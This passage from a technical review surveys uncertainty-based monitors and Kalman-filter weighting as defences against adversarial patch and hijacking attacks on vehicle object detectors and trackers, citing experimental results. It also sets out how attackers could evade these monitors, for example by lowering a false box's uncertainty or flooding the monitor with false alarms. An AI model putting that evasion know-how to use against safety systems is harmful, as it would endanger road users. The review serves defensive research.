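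If the detector misses the car in every pass, there is no box to score. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that ran the flood attack in CARLA) avoids this problem by scoring at an earlier stage. Many detectors start from a fixed grid of candidate positions, called anchors. For each anchor, the detector computes an objectness score, which estimates whether any object is there, before discarding weak candidates. The grid is the same in every pass, so the monitor can compare scores anchor by anchor, even for a hidden car, whose anchors are still there but have low scores.

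For example, seven of ten detectors might give an anchor a score of 0.05 while the other three give it 0.60. The standard deviation is 0.25, which suggests that something is there. If all ten give 0.05, the standard deviation is zero, whether the road is empty or an attack has lowered every score on a real car.

Some detectors discard weak candidates early, which complicates the comparison. For one of these, Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues had to read the scores at an intermediate stage and insert low-scoring dummy boxes wherever one of the detectors had no candidate.

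### False detections caused by printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) tested uncertainty as a way to spot attacks in photographs of real patches. The team printed 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photos of the patches in public places with their phones. The patch typically filled about 2 percent of the image.

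Printing weakened the patches considerably. Patches designed for Faster R-CNN made that network report a false detection in 89 percent of digital tests and 43 percent of photographs. They produced the intended class in 50 percent of digital tests and 17 percent of photographs.

The monitoring test used a Faster R-CNN model that had not been used to design the patches. Braunegg and colleagues gave every detection with a confidence above 0.3 two scores. The first, dropout uncertainty, measured how much the predicted class varied over repeated passes when half the values in a late layer were randomly switched off. Applying dropout any earlier would have changed the candidate regions from pass to pass. Applying it late also saves time, because only the last part of the network has to run repeatedly.

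The second score, feature density, estimates how common the network's internal description of a detection is, based on descriptions recorded from ordinary detections of the same class. A "person" detection gets a low density, and is suspicious, if its description is unlike those of almost all the persons recorded earlier.

The detector made 4,428 detections in the test photographs, 273 of them caused by patches. Braunegg and colleagues report that both scores distinguished the patch detections from the rest, but they show only ROC curves, without the areas under them. Adding density to uncertainty improved the separation only marginally. They suggest that uncertainty worked well because many patches produced a class other than the intended one, which would put those detections near a decision boundary.

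The detector's ordinary mistakes make these results harder to interpret. If it mistakes a colourful sign for a kite, that detection is probably uncertain, and so is a correct detection of an odd-looking chair. Both count as false alarms in this test. The photographs have no labels for ordinary objects, so Braunegg and colleagues couldn't compare scores for the detector's mistakes and its correct detections.

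This is a practical problem because patch detections are a small share of the total. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of the 273 patch detections and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the other 4,155. It would raise about 218 correct alarms and 416 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms would concern a patch. That share would be lower on a road, where almost no images would contain a patch, than in these photographs, which all did. A tracker could still benefit, since it should give less weight to a mistaken kite detection whatever caused it, but an operator looking for attacks would mostly find ordinary errors.

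The patches in the photographs were also conspicuous. Braunegg and colleagues trained a separate detector to find patches directly, and it reached an average precision of 0.94 (out of 1) under a lenient overlap rule. A version trained on patches of random noise also reached 0.94. It had presumably learned to find bright, highly textured shapes. A patch designed to blend in would be a harder test for any of these methods.

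### Disagreement between generated detectors

The patches in *APRICOT* make a detector report objects that aren't there. AdROD addresses the opposite attack, in which a patch hides a real object such as a stop sign. It uses a HyperNetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. For each frame, the HyperNetwork turns fresh random numbers into small changes to the weights of a standard YOLO detector, producing ten variants of it.

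Different weights alone gave limited protection, so Wu and colleagues also scramble the image. For each variant, they shuffle the pixels within 4-by-4 blocks, in an order set by the same random numbers that produced its weights. A patch tuned to the ordinary detector therefore reaches each variant in a different form. The variants are trained on images scrambled in this way, none of which contain attacks.

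The system has to combine the ten sets of detections without accumulating their mistakes. AdROD-I, the version that runs all the time, does this in four steps.

1. It computes the variance of the objectness scores at each anchor and ranks the anchors in the frame from most to least disagreement.
2. It keeps every detection with a confidence of at least 0.5.
3. It keeps a weaker detection only if its anchor is among the ten with the most disagreement.
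4. It merges the result with the output of the unmodified detector.

AdROD treats disagreement among the variants as a reason to keep a weak detection, because it suggests that a patch has hidden a real object from some of them but not others. This reverses the usual role of uncertainty, as in *APRICOT*, where an uncertain detection is treated as suspect. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary false detections with low confidence caused less disagreement than attacked objects did.

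That finding doesn't contradict the confusion in *APRICOT*. Dropout in a late layer changes how the network classifies a region it has already selected, whereas AdROD changes both the image and most of the network. AdROD therefore tests whether the network still finds evidence for an object after these changes.

The table shows what each part contributes against a stop-sign patch added digitally to photographs. Attack success is the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign, misclassifies it or locates it poorly. Clean accuracy is mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds objects and avoids false detections.

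| Version | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| Variants with different weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Variants with scrambled images only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Both, keeping every detection from any variant | 0.195 | 0.424 |
| Both, with the disagreement rule and merging | 0.195 | 0.541 |

The protection therefore comes from the variety of detectors. Measuring their disagreement did not lower the attack's success any further, but together with the merging step it recovered most of the accuracy lost by using varied detectors. AdROD-I isn't strictly a monitor. Every frame has ten anchors with the most disagreement, whether or not it was attacked, so the ranking alone can't be used to detect an attack. Ten anchors could also be too few if a patch hid several objects at once, a case the tests didn't cover because each image had only one attacked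 object.

Across ten combinations of object and patch, the attack succeeded in 9 to 29 percent of frames against AdROD-I and in 38 to 91 percent against the ordinary detector. A detector that Wu and colleagues trained on attacked stop signs did slightly better than AdROD-I on stop signs but much worse on cars, where attacks succeeded in at least half the frames.

With a printed patch on a private road, AdROD-I lowered the average attack success to 2.5 percent. A third-party vehicle security challenge was a harder test because the camera's wider view made the sign smaller in the image and the car was moving at 20 km/h. Attack success there fell from 72 to 22 percent in the better result and from 76 to 31 percent in the other.

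Even the weaker result could matter a great deal for tracking. If a tracker has a deletion age of five frames, an attack that hides the sign in 76 percent of frames has a 25 percent chance of hiding it throughout any given run of five. The chance falls to 0.3 percent if the attack hides the sign in only 31 percent of frames. Both chances are probably underestimates, because the calculation treats the attack's success in each frame as independent of the others.

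Running ten variants takes about 13 times as long as running one detector. On the vehicle computer that Wu and colleagues used, the rate fell from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.6 metres between frames, so a tracker has to match boxes across larger gaps. In a driving simulation with a stop sign, the slower detection did not cause AdROD-I to miss any stops, even at 40 km/h. But the sign was stationary, and Wu and colleagues did not test how well a tracker would follow other cars at this rate. Their second version, AdROD-II, avoids most of the slowdown by starting the variants only after a tracked object abruptly disappears.

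The method also worked on Faster R-CNN, where it reduced attack success from 64 to about 9 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 0.252 to 0.222. Neither version protects against patches that make the detector report nonexistent objects.

### Marking the patch itself

DUET uses a separate network to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, rather than measuring how unsure the detector is about an object. Some of the network's layers are Bayesian, so repeated passes give a range of probabilities for each pixel. Variational inference makes these ranges too narrow, so Chua and colleagues widen them. They then treat a pixel as patch-free only if the top of its range, the 95th percentile, is below the decision threshold.

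Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two pixels both have an average probability of 0.3. If the first pixel's range reaches 0.4 and the second's reaches 0.6, the system clears the first and marks the second as part of a patch. Greater uncertainty therefore makes a pixel more likely to be marked, which suits a safety application but tends to enlarge the marked area.

Chua and colleagues trained the network on photographs of flowers with small square attack patches and scored it by mean IoU, the average of the IoU for the patch and the IoU for the background. DUET scored 0.921, compared with 0.868 for a version with fixed weights. A high background IoU is easy to achieve because each patch covers less than 2 percent of the picture. If the background IoU was about 0.995 for both versions, the patch IoU was roughly 0.85 for DUET and 0.74 for the fixed-weight version.

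It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the Bayesian weights. The fixed version often marked too small an area and had no rule for adding doubtful pixels, so lowering its threshold might have had some of the same effect.

Results on a type of patch absent from training varied widely. The fixed version scored 0.519. A network that marked nothing would score about 0.49 if these patches were as small as those in training. Making the whole encoder (the first part of the network) Bayesian raised the score to 0.654, and making only the first three of its four blocks Bayesian raised it to 0.906. With only the last block Bayesian, the score was 0.516. With the entire network Bayesian, it was 0.087, apparently because training failed.

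Bayesian weights can therefore help with unfamiliar patches, but the benefit depends on where they are placed. Chua and colleagues compared 13 Bayesian versions and recommended two of them after seeing these test results, so the scores for those two probably overstate their performance somewhat. The tests used images of flowers, food and cropped road signs, so we don't know whether the system would leave ordinary billboards and shop fronts unmarked in street video.

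### Results on image classifiers

Most of the detailed figures come from classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Tests on classifiers don't require matching boxes, so the results probably overstate how well the same methods would work on a detector.

Ye and colleagues used radar images of ten classes of army vehicles. The attack added the signature of one to three small reflecting objects to each image, which lowered the accuracy of three classifiers from 97 or 98 percent to between 8 and 48 percent. Ye and colleagues then trained Bayesian versions of the classifiers and raised an alarm when the mutual information was high. They caught 81 to 92 percent of the attacked images at a false alarm rate of 20 percent, and 66 to 86 percent at a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

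That may be acceptable for an analyst who examines a few dozen radar images. But if one image in 100 is under attack, at most about 4 percent of the alarms will be correct at the higher false alarm rate. The threshold is also hard to set precisely. Ye and colleagues chose it using 50 clean and 50 attacked images, and with so few clean images, a threshold intended to give 10 percent false alarms could plausibly give anywhere from 3 to 22 percent.

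AEGIS adds an evidential classifier to a test of stability. It makes ten altered copies of an image by flipping it, blurring it, changing its brightness and so on. A standard classifier then processes the original and the copies. From the results, AEGIS calculates five numbers:

- how often the label differs from the label of the original
- how many copies disagree with the most common label
- how closely the network's early features match their average over the copies
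- how closely its middle features match theirs
- the average entropy of the answers

An evidential network uses these five numbers to classify the input as clean or as one of five kinds of attack, and it also outputs an uncertainty. Computing the numbers takes eleven passes through the standard classifier, so the method loses the usual advantage of evidential networks, which is that they need only one pass. A separate network examines the image for visible signs of attack.

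AEGIS detected two standard attacks that spread small changes over the image with areas under the ROC curve of 0.96 and 0.94. The area was 0.91 for patches, 0.88 for geometric distortions and 0.87 for a combined attack that AEGIS was not trained on. When Boughdiri and colleagues replaced the evidential network with an ordinary one, the overall area fell from 0.92 to 0.86, which is the best evidence that the evidential output helped.

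The description of the system is inconsistent, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. Boughdiri and colleagues say that they trained the evidential network only on clean images, but a network can't learn to name five kinds of attack from clean examples alone. Their printed algorithm also never uses the separate network's output, although removing that network lowers the area by nearly five points. All the images were small (64 by 64 pixels in the main tests), and none of the patches were physical.

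Zhou and colleagues test a batch of images at once, which lets them fix the false alarm rate in advance. Their method, USAD, is a permutation test:

1. It calculates how much the new batch differs from a reference set of clean images.
2. It mixes the two sets, divides them at random into groups of the original sizes and calculates the difference again.
3. It repeats the second step many times, which shows how large the difference can be by chance.
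4. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds a chosen percentile of the random ones, such as the 95th.

An older version of this test mainly compares the average position of the two sets in the network's feature space. Zhou and colleagues found that it detected a smaller share of attacked batches as batch size fell: 91 percent with 100 images per batch, 78 percent with 50 and 59 percent with 20.

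Comparing averages can miss an attack that changes only the spread of the features. If clean images have feature values of −1 and 1 and attacked images have −3 and 3, both averages are zero but the variances are 1 and 9. USAD therefore also compares the spread of the clean images with that of the new batch. It measures spread as one minus the average similarity between pairs of images, where similarity ranges from 0 to 1. If the average similarity is 0.7 for clean images and 0.5 for the new batch, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.2. USAD also adds random noise to each image and compares how the features respond, in case attacked images are less stable.

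With these changes, Zhou and colleagues report detecting essentially every attacked batch of only ten images when the attacker could change each pixel by 4 levels out of 255. The older methods were at least 24.8 percent worse. The team also varied the share of attacked images in a batch from 100 to 20 percent.

Collecting a batch of ten frames takes a third of a second, which would be a tolerable delay. But a hijacking attack needs only two or three frames, so only 20 to 30 percent of the batch would be attacked, which is at the difficult end of the range tested.

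Video also violates the assumption behind the test's guarantee on false alarms, which is that a clean batch resembles a random sample from the reference set. Ten consecutive frames of one street resemble each other far more than randomly sampled images do, and they may differ from the reference images, for example because it is raining. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the data can set off an alarm. A vehicle would need reference images that matched its current surroundings, or a different way to set the threshold.

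### Attackers who also lower the uncertainty

The main objection to all these methods is that an attacker can lower the uncertainty as well as change the detector's output. A network need not be uncertain when it is wrong, and the monitor calculates its score from the same image and often from the same network. A white-box attacker can therefore search for an image that produces both a wrong output and a low uncertainty score.

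In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods. Braunegg and colleagues cite that study for the view that dropout uncertainty is harder to evade than feature density. This supports choosing dropout uncertainty over feature density, but it doesn't show that dropout uncertainty can be relied on to detect attacks.

Ledda and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, considered an attacker who tries to manipulate a model's uncertainty to mislead the person or component relying on it, whether or not the model's answer changes. They found that attacks aimed only at the uncertainty manipulated it more than attacks that also had to cause a wrong answer. In a tracker whose filter gives more weight to confident detections, an attacker could lower the uncertainty of a false box and make it more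 harmful than it would be without the monitor. An attacker could also raise the uncertainty in ordinary traffic until someone switches the monitor off.

None of APRICOT, DUET, the radar study or AEGIS includes an adaptive attack on its own uncertainty scores. Even without one, the radar monitor missed 14 to 34 percent of attacks at a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

One reply is that randomness keeps the attacker from knowing which network to deceive. Wu and colleagues tested this for AdROD with attackers who knew the whole design except the random numbers used in each frame. Some of these attackers prepared their patches against variants they had generated themselves. The ranges in the table cover different levels of attacker knowledge.

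| What the attacker prepared against | Success against the ordinary detector | Success against AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary detector alone | 0.728 | 0.195 |
| The ordinary detector and two variants | 0.621–0.628 | 0.241–0.257 |
| The ordinary detector and ten variants | 0.222–0.326 | 0.153–0.184 |

Knowing the design helped the attacker only slightly, raising success from 0.195 to 0.257 at best. In the last row, the patch prepared against ten variants was weak even against the ordinary detector. This is surprising, because preparing against ten variants imitates the real defence more closely than preparing against two, and should work at least as well. Wu and colleagues explain that one patch can't easily hide an object from so many networks. But their search may also have stopped short of the best patch, in which case an attacker who searched longer would do better than the table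 suggests.

They then tried an attack that also reduced the disagreement between variants. At all six strengths they tested, it succeeded less often than the same attack without that addition. Their explanation is that making the variants agree interferes with hiding the object.

The conflict only affects attacks that deceive some of the variants. If a patch hides a stop sign from all ten, AdROD-I has no disagreement to detect, and the attacker achieves both goals. The uncertainty score therefore adds no protection beyond the difficulty of deceiving all ten variants with one patch. This is even harder with a printed patch, because the variants change in every frame.

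Zhou and colleagues also report that USAD remained robust against an adaptive attack. That result concerns batches of images given to a classifier.

A hijacking attack can shift a car's box without creating doubt about whether the car is present. The scores used for detectors measure uncertainty about an object's class or presence, so the detector can still report a car with high confidence when its box has moved half a metre to the side. Detecting the shift would require an estimate of uncertainty in the box's position, or a comparison with where the car was in earlier frames.

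## Experiments on weighting detections by their uncertainty

After an alarm, the tracker can use the suspect box as normal, discard it and let the track coast, or give it less weight by raising the measurement noise covariance $R$ for that detection. Raising $R$ makes the filter rely more on its own prediction. Choosing the right weight requires an estimate of how far the box may be from the object, which the class and objectness scores used by most monitors don't provide.

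### What a larger R does to the track

Suppose a filter follows one coordinate of a car's position, and the variance of its prediction is 1 square metre. If the detection's variance $R$ is also 1, the gain is $1/(1+1)$, or 0.5, and a detection 1 m from the predicted position moves the track 0.5 m. If the tracker raises $R$ to 9 because the detection is uncertain, the gain falls to $1/(1+9)$, or 0.1, and the track moves only 0.1 m. Unlike residual clipping, this weighting doesn't limit the effect of a large residual when the detection's uncertainty is low.

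The protection weakens if the uncertainty lasts, because the filter gains little information from detections it has discounted and its own prediction becomes less certain. The table assumes that ordinary motion adds 0.5 to the variance between frames and that every detection lies 1 m to the side of the predicted path.

| Uncertain frames | Gain with $R$ = 9 | Total movement of the track, $R$ = 9 | Total movement, $R$ = 1 |
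|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.22 m | 0.75 m |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.35 m | 0.88 m |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.46 m | 0.94 m |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.56 m | 0.97 m |

After five frames, the larger $R$ reduces the error from 0.97 m to 0.56 m if the detections are false. If the car really has swerved, the track is still 0.44 m behind it, compared with 0.03 m for the ordinary filter. The filter can't distinguish these cases, so the benefit depends entirely on whether the uncertainty is higher for false boxes than for true ones.

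The filter is also vulnerable just after an uncertain period. After five uncertain frames, the first detection with an $R$ of 1 has a gain of 0.69 instead of the usual 0.5, so a false box with low uncertainty does more harm at that point than it would in the ordinary filter.

### Wider gates and wrong matches

A tracker that gates on the Mahalanobis distance divides the squared residual by $P + R$, so raising $R$ also widens the gate. With a threshold of 6.63, which admits 99 percent of genuine detections, the gate in this example extends 3.6 m to each side when $R$ is 1 and 8.1 m when $R$ is 9. On a road with lanes 3.5 m wide, the wider gate includes cars two lanes away.

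The maximum shift from one accepted detection still falls, from 1.8 m to 0.8 m, because the lower gain outweighs the wider gate. The greater danger is that the tracker will match the wrong car. Suppose one detection is 2.5 m from the prediction with an $R$ of 1, and another is 5 m away with an $R$ of 9. Their squared distances, scaled by uncertainty, are $6.25/2 = 3.1$ and $25/10 = 2.5$, so a tracker that minimises this scaled distance chooses the box that is further away and less certain.

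Ranking the pairs by their full Gaussian likelihood corrects this, because the likelihood includes a penalty, $\ln(P+R)$, that grows with uncertainty. The scores become 3.8 and 4.8, and the tracker selects the nearer box. A simpler remedy is to use a fixed $R$ for matching and the variable $R$ only for the update.

### Four sources of uncertainty

*UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) obtains $R$ from boxes that the detector would otherwise throw away. A detector usually produces many overlapping candidates for one object, and non-maximum suppression keeps only the best. UTrack uses the four variances of the candidates' positions, widths and heights as $R$, which requires no extra passes through the network. The tracker ran at about 27 frames a second, compared with 32 for the version with a fixed $R$.

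UTrack can also use the uncertainty in matching, by estimating an error for each overlap between a track and a detection. If two detections overlap a track equally well within that error, it breaks the tie by comparing box sizes or, for pedestrians, walking rhythm. A walking person's box widens and narrows with each stride, which distinguishes them from someone standing still.

A detector can instead learn to output a variance along with each box. In *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, Küppers (2023) trained a Faster R-CNN detector to do this and used the variances as $R$ in both the filter and the gate. His tracker matches by squared Mahalanobis distance without the penalty for vagueness, so an uncertain box could win a match, as in the example above.

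The predicted variances need not agree with the detector's real errors, so Küppers calibrated them. The simplest of his methods multiplies every standard deviation by one factor $w$, where

$$w^2 = \text{average of}\ \frac{(\text{actual error})^2}{(\text{predicted standard deviation})^2}$$

If the actual errors are typically half as large as predicted, $w$ is 0.5. On driving images from Berkeley DeepDrive, this reduced the average gap between predicted variance and squared error from 19.7 to 3.4 square pixels. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, it left the gap for the same type of detector almost unchanged, at about 33.

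Küppers also found that box errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. A Kalman filter assumes Gaussian errors, so even with a well-calibrated variance it will underestimate how often very large errors occur.

*CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict $R$. It tracks pedestrians on the ground with several cameras. For each detection, the network receives ten numbers, including the estimated distance, the size of the box, the detector's confidence and the disagreement between different distance estimates. The system uses the predicted $R$ when it matches detections from different cameras, combines them into one position, and updates the filter.

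Muthali, Laine and Tomlin (2021), in *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms*, are concerned with objects unlike those in the detector's training data, although they never measure that difference. They use no covariance. Their particle filter represents the possible positions of all objects by a set of guesses, called particles. Each of the 50 particles receives its own detections from a separate pass of the network with dropout.

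The method also randomises which boxes count as detections for each particle. A box with a confidence of 0.69 counts for about 69 percent of the particles, whereas a tracker with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would ignore it. Small changes in confidence between frames therefore no longer make an object vanish and reappear.

### Changes in tracking scores

The table gives Küppers's main results for calibrating the confidence score, which his tracker uses to estimate whether a track corresponds to a real object.

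| Study | Where the uncertainty enters | Data | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthali and colleagues | Detections given to each particle | Waymo driving video | MOTA 7.1 → 8.5% |
| Küppers | Probability that a track is real | Berkeley DeepDrive | MOTA 36.8 → 47.4% |
| Solano-Carrillo and colleagues | $R$ in the filter | DanceTrack (group dances) | HOTA 53.8 → 55.8%, MOTA unchanged at 89.7% |
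| Roberts and colleagues | $R$ in matching, combining and filtering | WildTrack, in simulated bad conditions | IDF1 75.8 → 77.6% |

Muthali and colleagues achieved a relative gain of 20 percent, but from a very low base, since both trackers missed more than 80 percent of the objects. They had trained the detector only on images without pedestrians or cyclists. On clips containing these unfamiliar objects, MOTA rose from 5.8 to 7.4 percent. False positives and identity changes also fell, which suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from accepting more boxes.

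Dropout made that version too slow for a vehicle, so the team built a faster one for an autonomous Cessna. The new version classified each pixel as occupied or empty and estimated the uncertainty of that classification in a single pass, then gave uncertain pixels less influence on the track. Running at more than five frames a second, it enabled the aircraft to follow another plane down a runway, although the detector's training data contained no planes. This was a demonstration, with no tracking scores or comparison to another system.

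Küppers's ten-point gain came mainly from removing false tracks. False positives fell from 3.06 to 1.41 per frame, but missed objects rose from 3.16 to 3.88. The tracker followed 24 percent of objects for less than a fifth of their time in view, up from 18 percent. Küppers notes that missed objects are the more serious error in a safety application and suggests changing the threshold to recover some of them. The increase in missed objects would also help an attacker trying to hide a car, because lower confidence makes the tracker drop the car sooner.

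The gain in UTrack came largely from better association, which makes sense because a better $R$ improves the predictions used for matching. But on MOT20, where crowds are dense, the fixed $R$ tended to do better. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the candidate boxes of neighbouring people overlap there and distort the variances. On DanceTrack, a tracker that also compared appearance scored 61.3, so the variable $R$ was not a substitute for comparing appearance.

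CalibTrack's results also depend on the tracker and the scene. On WildTrack, a recording of a public area by seven cameras, the learned $R$ gave the highest IDF1 in bad conditions with all three trackers Roberts and colleagues tried, but with one of them MOTA was 6 points lower than with a hand-tuned $R$. MultiviewX is a simulated scene with about twice as many pedestrians, and a better $R$ can't restore detections that are missed because the crowd hides people. On this dataset, the learned $R$ was slightly better in some comparisons and slightly worse in others.

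### Better calibration without better tracking

CalibTrack compares calibration and tracking most directly, because Roberts and colleagues changed only $R$ and kept the same detections. They measured calibration as the average squared error divided by the value that $R$ implies. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 2 means that the average squared error is twice that value. The table gives the results on WildTrack for one tracker.

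| Source of $R$ | Ratio, clean | Ratio, bad conditions | IDF1, clean | IDF1, bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned rule based on distance | 0.45 | 0.86 | 95.5 | 75.8 |
| Divided by the detector's confidence | 1.47 | 2.73 | 84.4 | 75.4 |
| Hand-tuned rule, rescaled by one factor | 4.00 | 7.67 | 91.2 | 73.2 |
| Learned for each detection | 1.13 | 1.58 | 89.6 | 77.6 |

On clean video, the hand-tuned $R$ gave the best tracking, even though it was more than twice as large as the errors justified. The learned $R$ was much better calibrated but scored 6 points lower. Similarly, when Roberts and colleagues compared ways of training their network, the version with the best average calibration in bad conditions did not track best.

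Some of the clean-data gap may be due to chance, because the test covered only 40 frames, or 20 seconds of video. When the team repeated the experiment on five stretches of video and averaged over the three trackers, the learned $R$ was only 0.4 points behind on clean MOTA, compared with about 3 points in the original test. The advantage in bad conditions held up better, at 2.6 points of IDF1.

A single correction factor worked poorly because errors varied so much between detections. In bad conditions, the fifth of detections with the lowest confidence had squared errors about 15 times as large as the rescaled $R$ predicted. Confidence gives some information about this variation, but dividing by it didn't improve tracking on WildTrack, even in bad conditions.

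Roberts and colleagues also tested a filter that estimates $R$ from its residuals. After each match, it subtracts the prediction's variance from the squared residual and moves $R$ a small step towards the result. In bad conditions on WildTrack, this lowered MOTA from 74.3 to 73.4 with the hand-tuned $R$ and raised it from 72.3 to 72.6 with the confidence-scaled $R$.

In such a filter, with a step of 10 percent and the starting values of the worked example, a false box 3 m from the prediction raises $R$ from 1 to 1.7 and lowers the gain to 0.37. But a residual of 1 m is smaller than the typical residual the filter predicts, so $R$ falls to 0.9 and the gain rises slightly. An attacker who keeps the residuals small would therefore gain influence over the track.

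### None of the four faced a deliberate attack

Muthali and colleagues tested on unfamiliar objects, and Küppers used ordinary driving video. The bad conditions in CalibTrack were simulated rain, snow, fog and dust, random pixel noise, and a brown tint like that of an ageing camera. Roberts and colleagues also retrained the detector for each condition, so it never processed unfamiliar kinds of images.

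UTrack comes closest to an adversarial test in its wording, because Solano-Carrillo and colleagues describe "random two-pixel attacks". They swapped two randomly chosen pixels in each frame and repeated the whole run with different random choices, 20 times on most datasets, to see how much the scores varied. This replaced running several models, which would have taken more computation. Two pixels are about one in a million in a high-definition frame, and these were not chosen to make the detector fail, so the test provides little evidence about perturbations that an attacker has optimised.

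UTrack's response to a real displacement attack would depend on how many of a car's candidate boxes the attack moves. If half of the boxes stay in place and the other half move 0.5 m, their standard deviation is at least 0.25 m, so $R$ rises and the filter gives the resulting box less weight. If the attack moves all the candidates together, their spread stays small and the filter gives the false box full weight.

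Muthali and colleagues' random thresholds might help against an attack that only partly hides a car. If the attack lowers the car's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, about 15 of the 50 particles still receive the detection, while a fixed threshold of 0.7 would remove it. But about 15 particles would also receive a false box with a confidence of 0.3.

### Evidence from lane centring

The most relevant result under attack comes from a different task, keeping a car in the middle of its lane. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao and colleagues (2021) combined the perception network's uncertainty with a motion prediction, so that the car relied less on the camera when the uncertainty was high. They reported an improvement of 55 to 90 percent over the unmodified system under attack.

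This supports the idea that a vehicle can limit the harm from a corrupted image by relying on its prediction for a while. It also suggests that at least some attacks raise the uncertainty enough to be useful. Both points could apply to object tracking, where the filter already supplies a prediction.

The size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over. A car can predict its position in the lane fairly well for a short time, because it measures its own speed and steering, and lanes usually curve gradually. It can't measure what another driver is about to do. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², a constant-velocity prediction is wrong by 4 m after one second.

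A lane-centring system also doesn't have to decide which detection belongs to which track, so a wider gate can't lead it to follow the wrong object. Nor does it have to maintain identities or decide when an object has disappeared. A percentage improvement in staying in lane therefore can't be converted into a change in MOTA or into the number of frames needed for a hijack.

### Why calibration on clean data isn't enough

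A detector is calibrated if its stated uncertainties match its errors on average. For example, among all the boxes to which it assigns a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the typical error is 0.1 m. This holds only for images like those in the calibration set, and it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular box. As with the monitors, an attacker can search for images that combine a large error with a low uncertainty.

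A few such images would hardly affect a calibration test. Suppose 10,000 detections are perfectly calibrated, and an attack gives three of them errors of ten predicted standard deviations. The average ratio of squared error to predicted variance rises from 1 to only 1.03, even though three frames are enough to hijack a track.

Calibration can drift even without an attack. On WildTrack, the ratios for the three sources of $R$ other than the learned one nearly doubled between clean and altered video. One of the three was the rescaled rule, even though Roberts and colleagues had fitted its single factor on a mixture of clean and altered video. The ratio for the learned $R$ rose by 40 percent, although its training data included the same types of rain, fog and noise. When Roberts and colleagues left the test condition out of that training, the learned $R$ scored lower on MOTA than the hand-tuned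 one. An attack designed after the system was trained is also missing from the training data, and it is chosen to do harm.

A variable $R$ can make the worst case worse than a fixed $R$ would. In the worked example, if an attack makes a false box look so certain that $R$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and a box 1 m away moves the track 0.91 m instead of 0.5 m.

A floor under $R$ would limit this harm. If the tracker can raise $R$ above its usual value but never lower it, the false box in this example has a gain of only 0.5. The track is still vulnerable after five uncertain frames, when a detection with the usual $R$ has a gain of 0.69. A floor also prevents the tracker from following unusually good detections more closely, which may be part of the benefit on clean data. CalibTrack already has a partial floor, because it adds a fixed covariance for errors in the cameras'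 positions to every $R$ it predicts. Even with a floor, an attacker could raise the uncertainty of true detections, which would make the track slow to follow a car that swerves.

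## Experiments on checking consistency over time

Comparing detections with earlier frames may reveal an attack that the detector's uncertainty does not. Real cars don't vanish from the middle of a road or suddenly appear eight metres ahead, and pedestrians don't move as fast as motorway traffic. Several monitors check for violations of patterns like these.

Some monitors compare the detector's output across nearby frames. Others compare detections or tracks with a second estimate of the objects' positions, or compare an object's motion with the class the detector assigns to it.

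### Weighted average precision

Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, mainly compare detections within a single frame. The detector, YOLOv3, processes each frame twice, once as recorded and once with fewer brightness levels per colour. This "squeezing" should hardly change the detections in a clean frame, but it may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. The monitor then calculates a distance between the two sets of detections.

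1. It matches boxes that have the same class and enough overlap.
2. For each matched pair, it measures the area the boxes don't share and the difference in confidence.
3. For boxes that appear in only one set, it adds up the areas and the confidence scores.
4. It combines these results in a weighted average and flags the frame if the average exceeds a threshold.

Measuring area keeps small, distant objects from dominating the result. Suppose a frame contains a nearby car of 30,000 pixels and a distant one of 200, and squeezing makes the detector lose the distant one. Mean average precision (mAP), the measure used in earlier work, gives both cars equal weight, whereas the loss by area is less than 1 percent. Weighting by area also makes the monitor less sensitive to an attack that hides a distant pedestrian, although the confidence scores partly compensate.

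Time matters only in the last step, which raises an alarm when three consecutive frames exceed the threshold. Li and Velipasalar argue that a tracker ignores brief detector failures, and they chose three frames because of Jia and colleagues' hijacking results. Their printed formula doesn't quite express this rule. It assigns each frame +1 or −1 and multiplies the values, so two clean frames and one suspicious frame give +1, the same result as three suspicious frames.

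The monitor was tested on driving video from Berkeley DeepDrive and Cityscapes with attacked frames inserted. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Change to the image | mAP, one frame | Weighted, one frame | mAP, three frames | Weighted, three frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 67.6 | 72.1 | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| Random noise | 62.9 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| Brightness | 60.1 | 68.1 | 71.1 | 73.8 |

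In every row, the three-frame rule helped more than the new distance measure. Only the first row involves a perturbation designed to fool the detector.

Li and Velipasalar claim an improvement of 17.76 points over a single-frame mAP method, from 67.6 to 85.4. But elsewhere in the paper, the same method scores about 80 percent against the same attack with the same squeezing, which makes the improvement only about 5 points. They plot ROC curves but don't state a false alarm rate, and the introduction has a placeholder, "x%", where the rate should be. On adaptive attacks, they say only that their measure may still do better than mAP.

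### Requiring several alarms in a row

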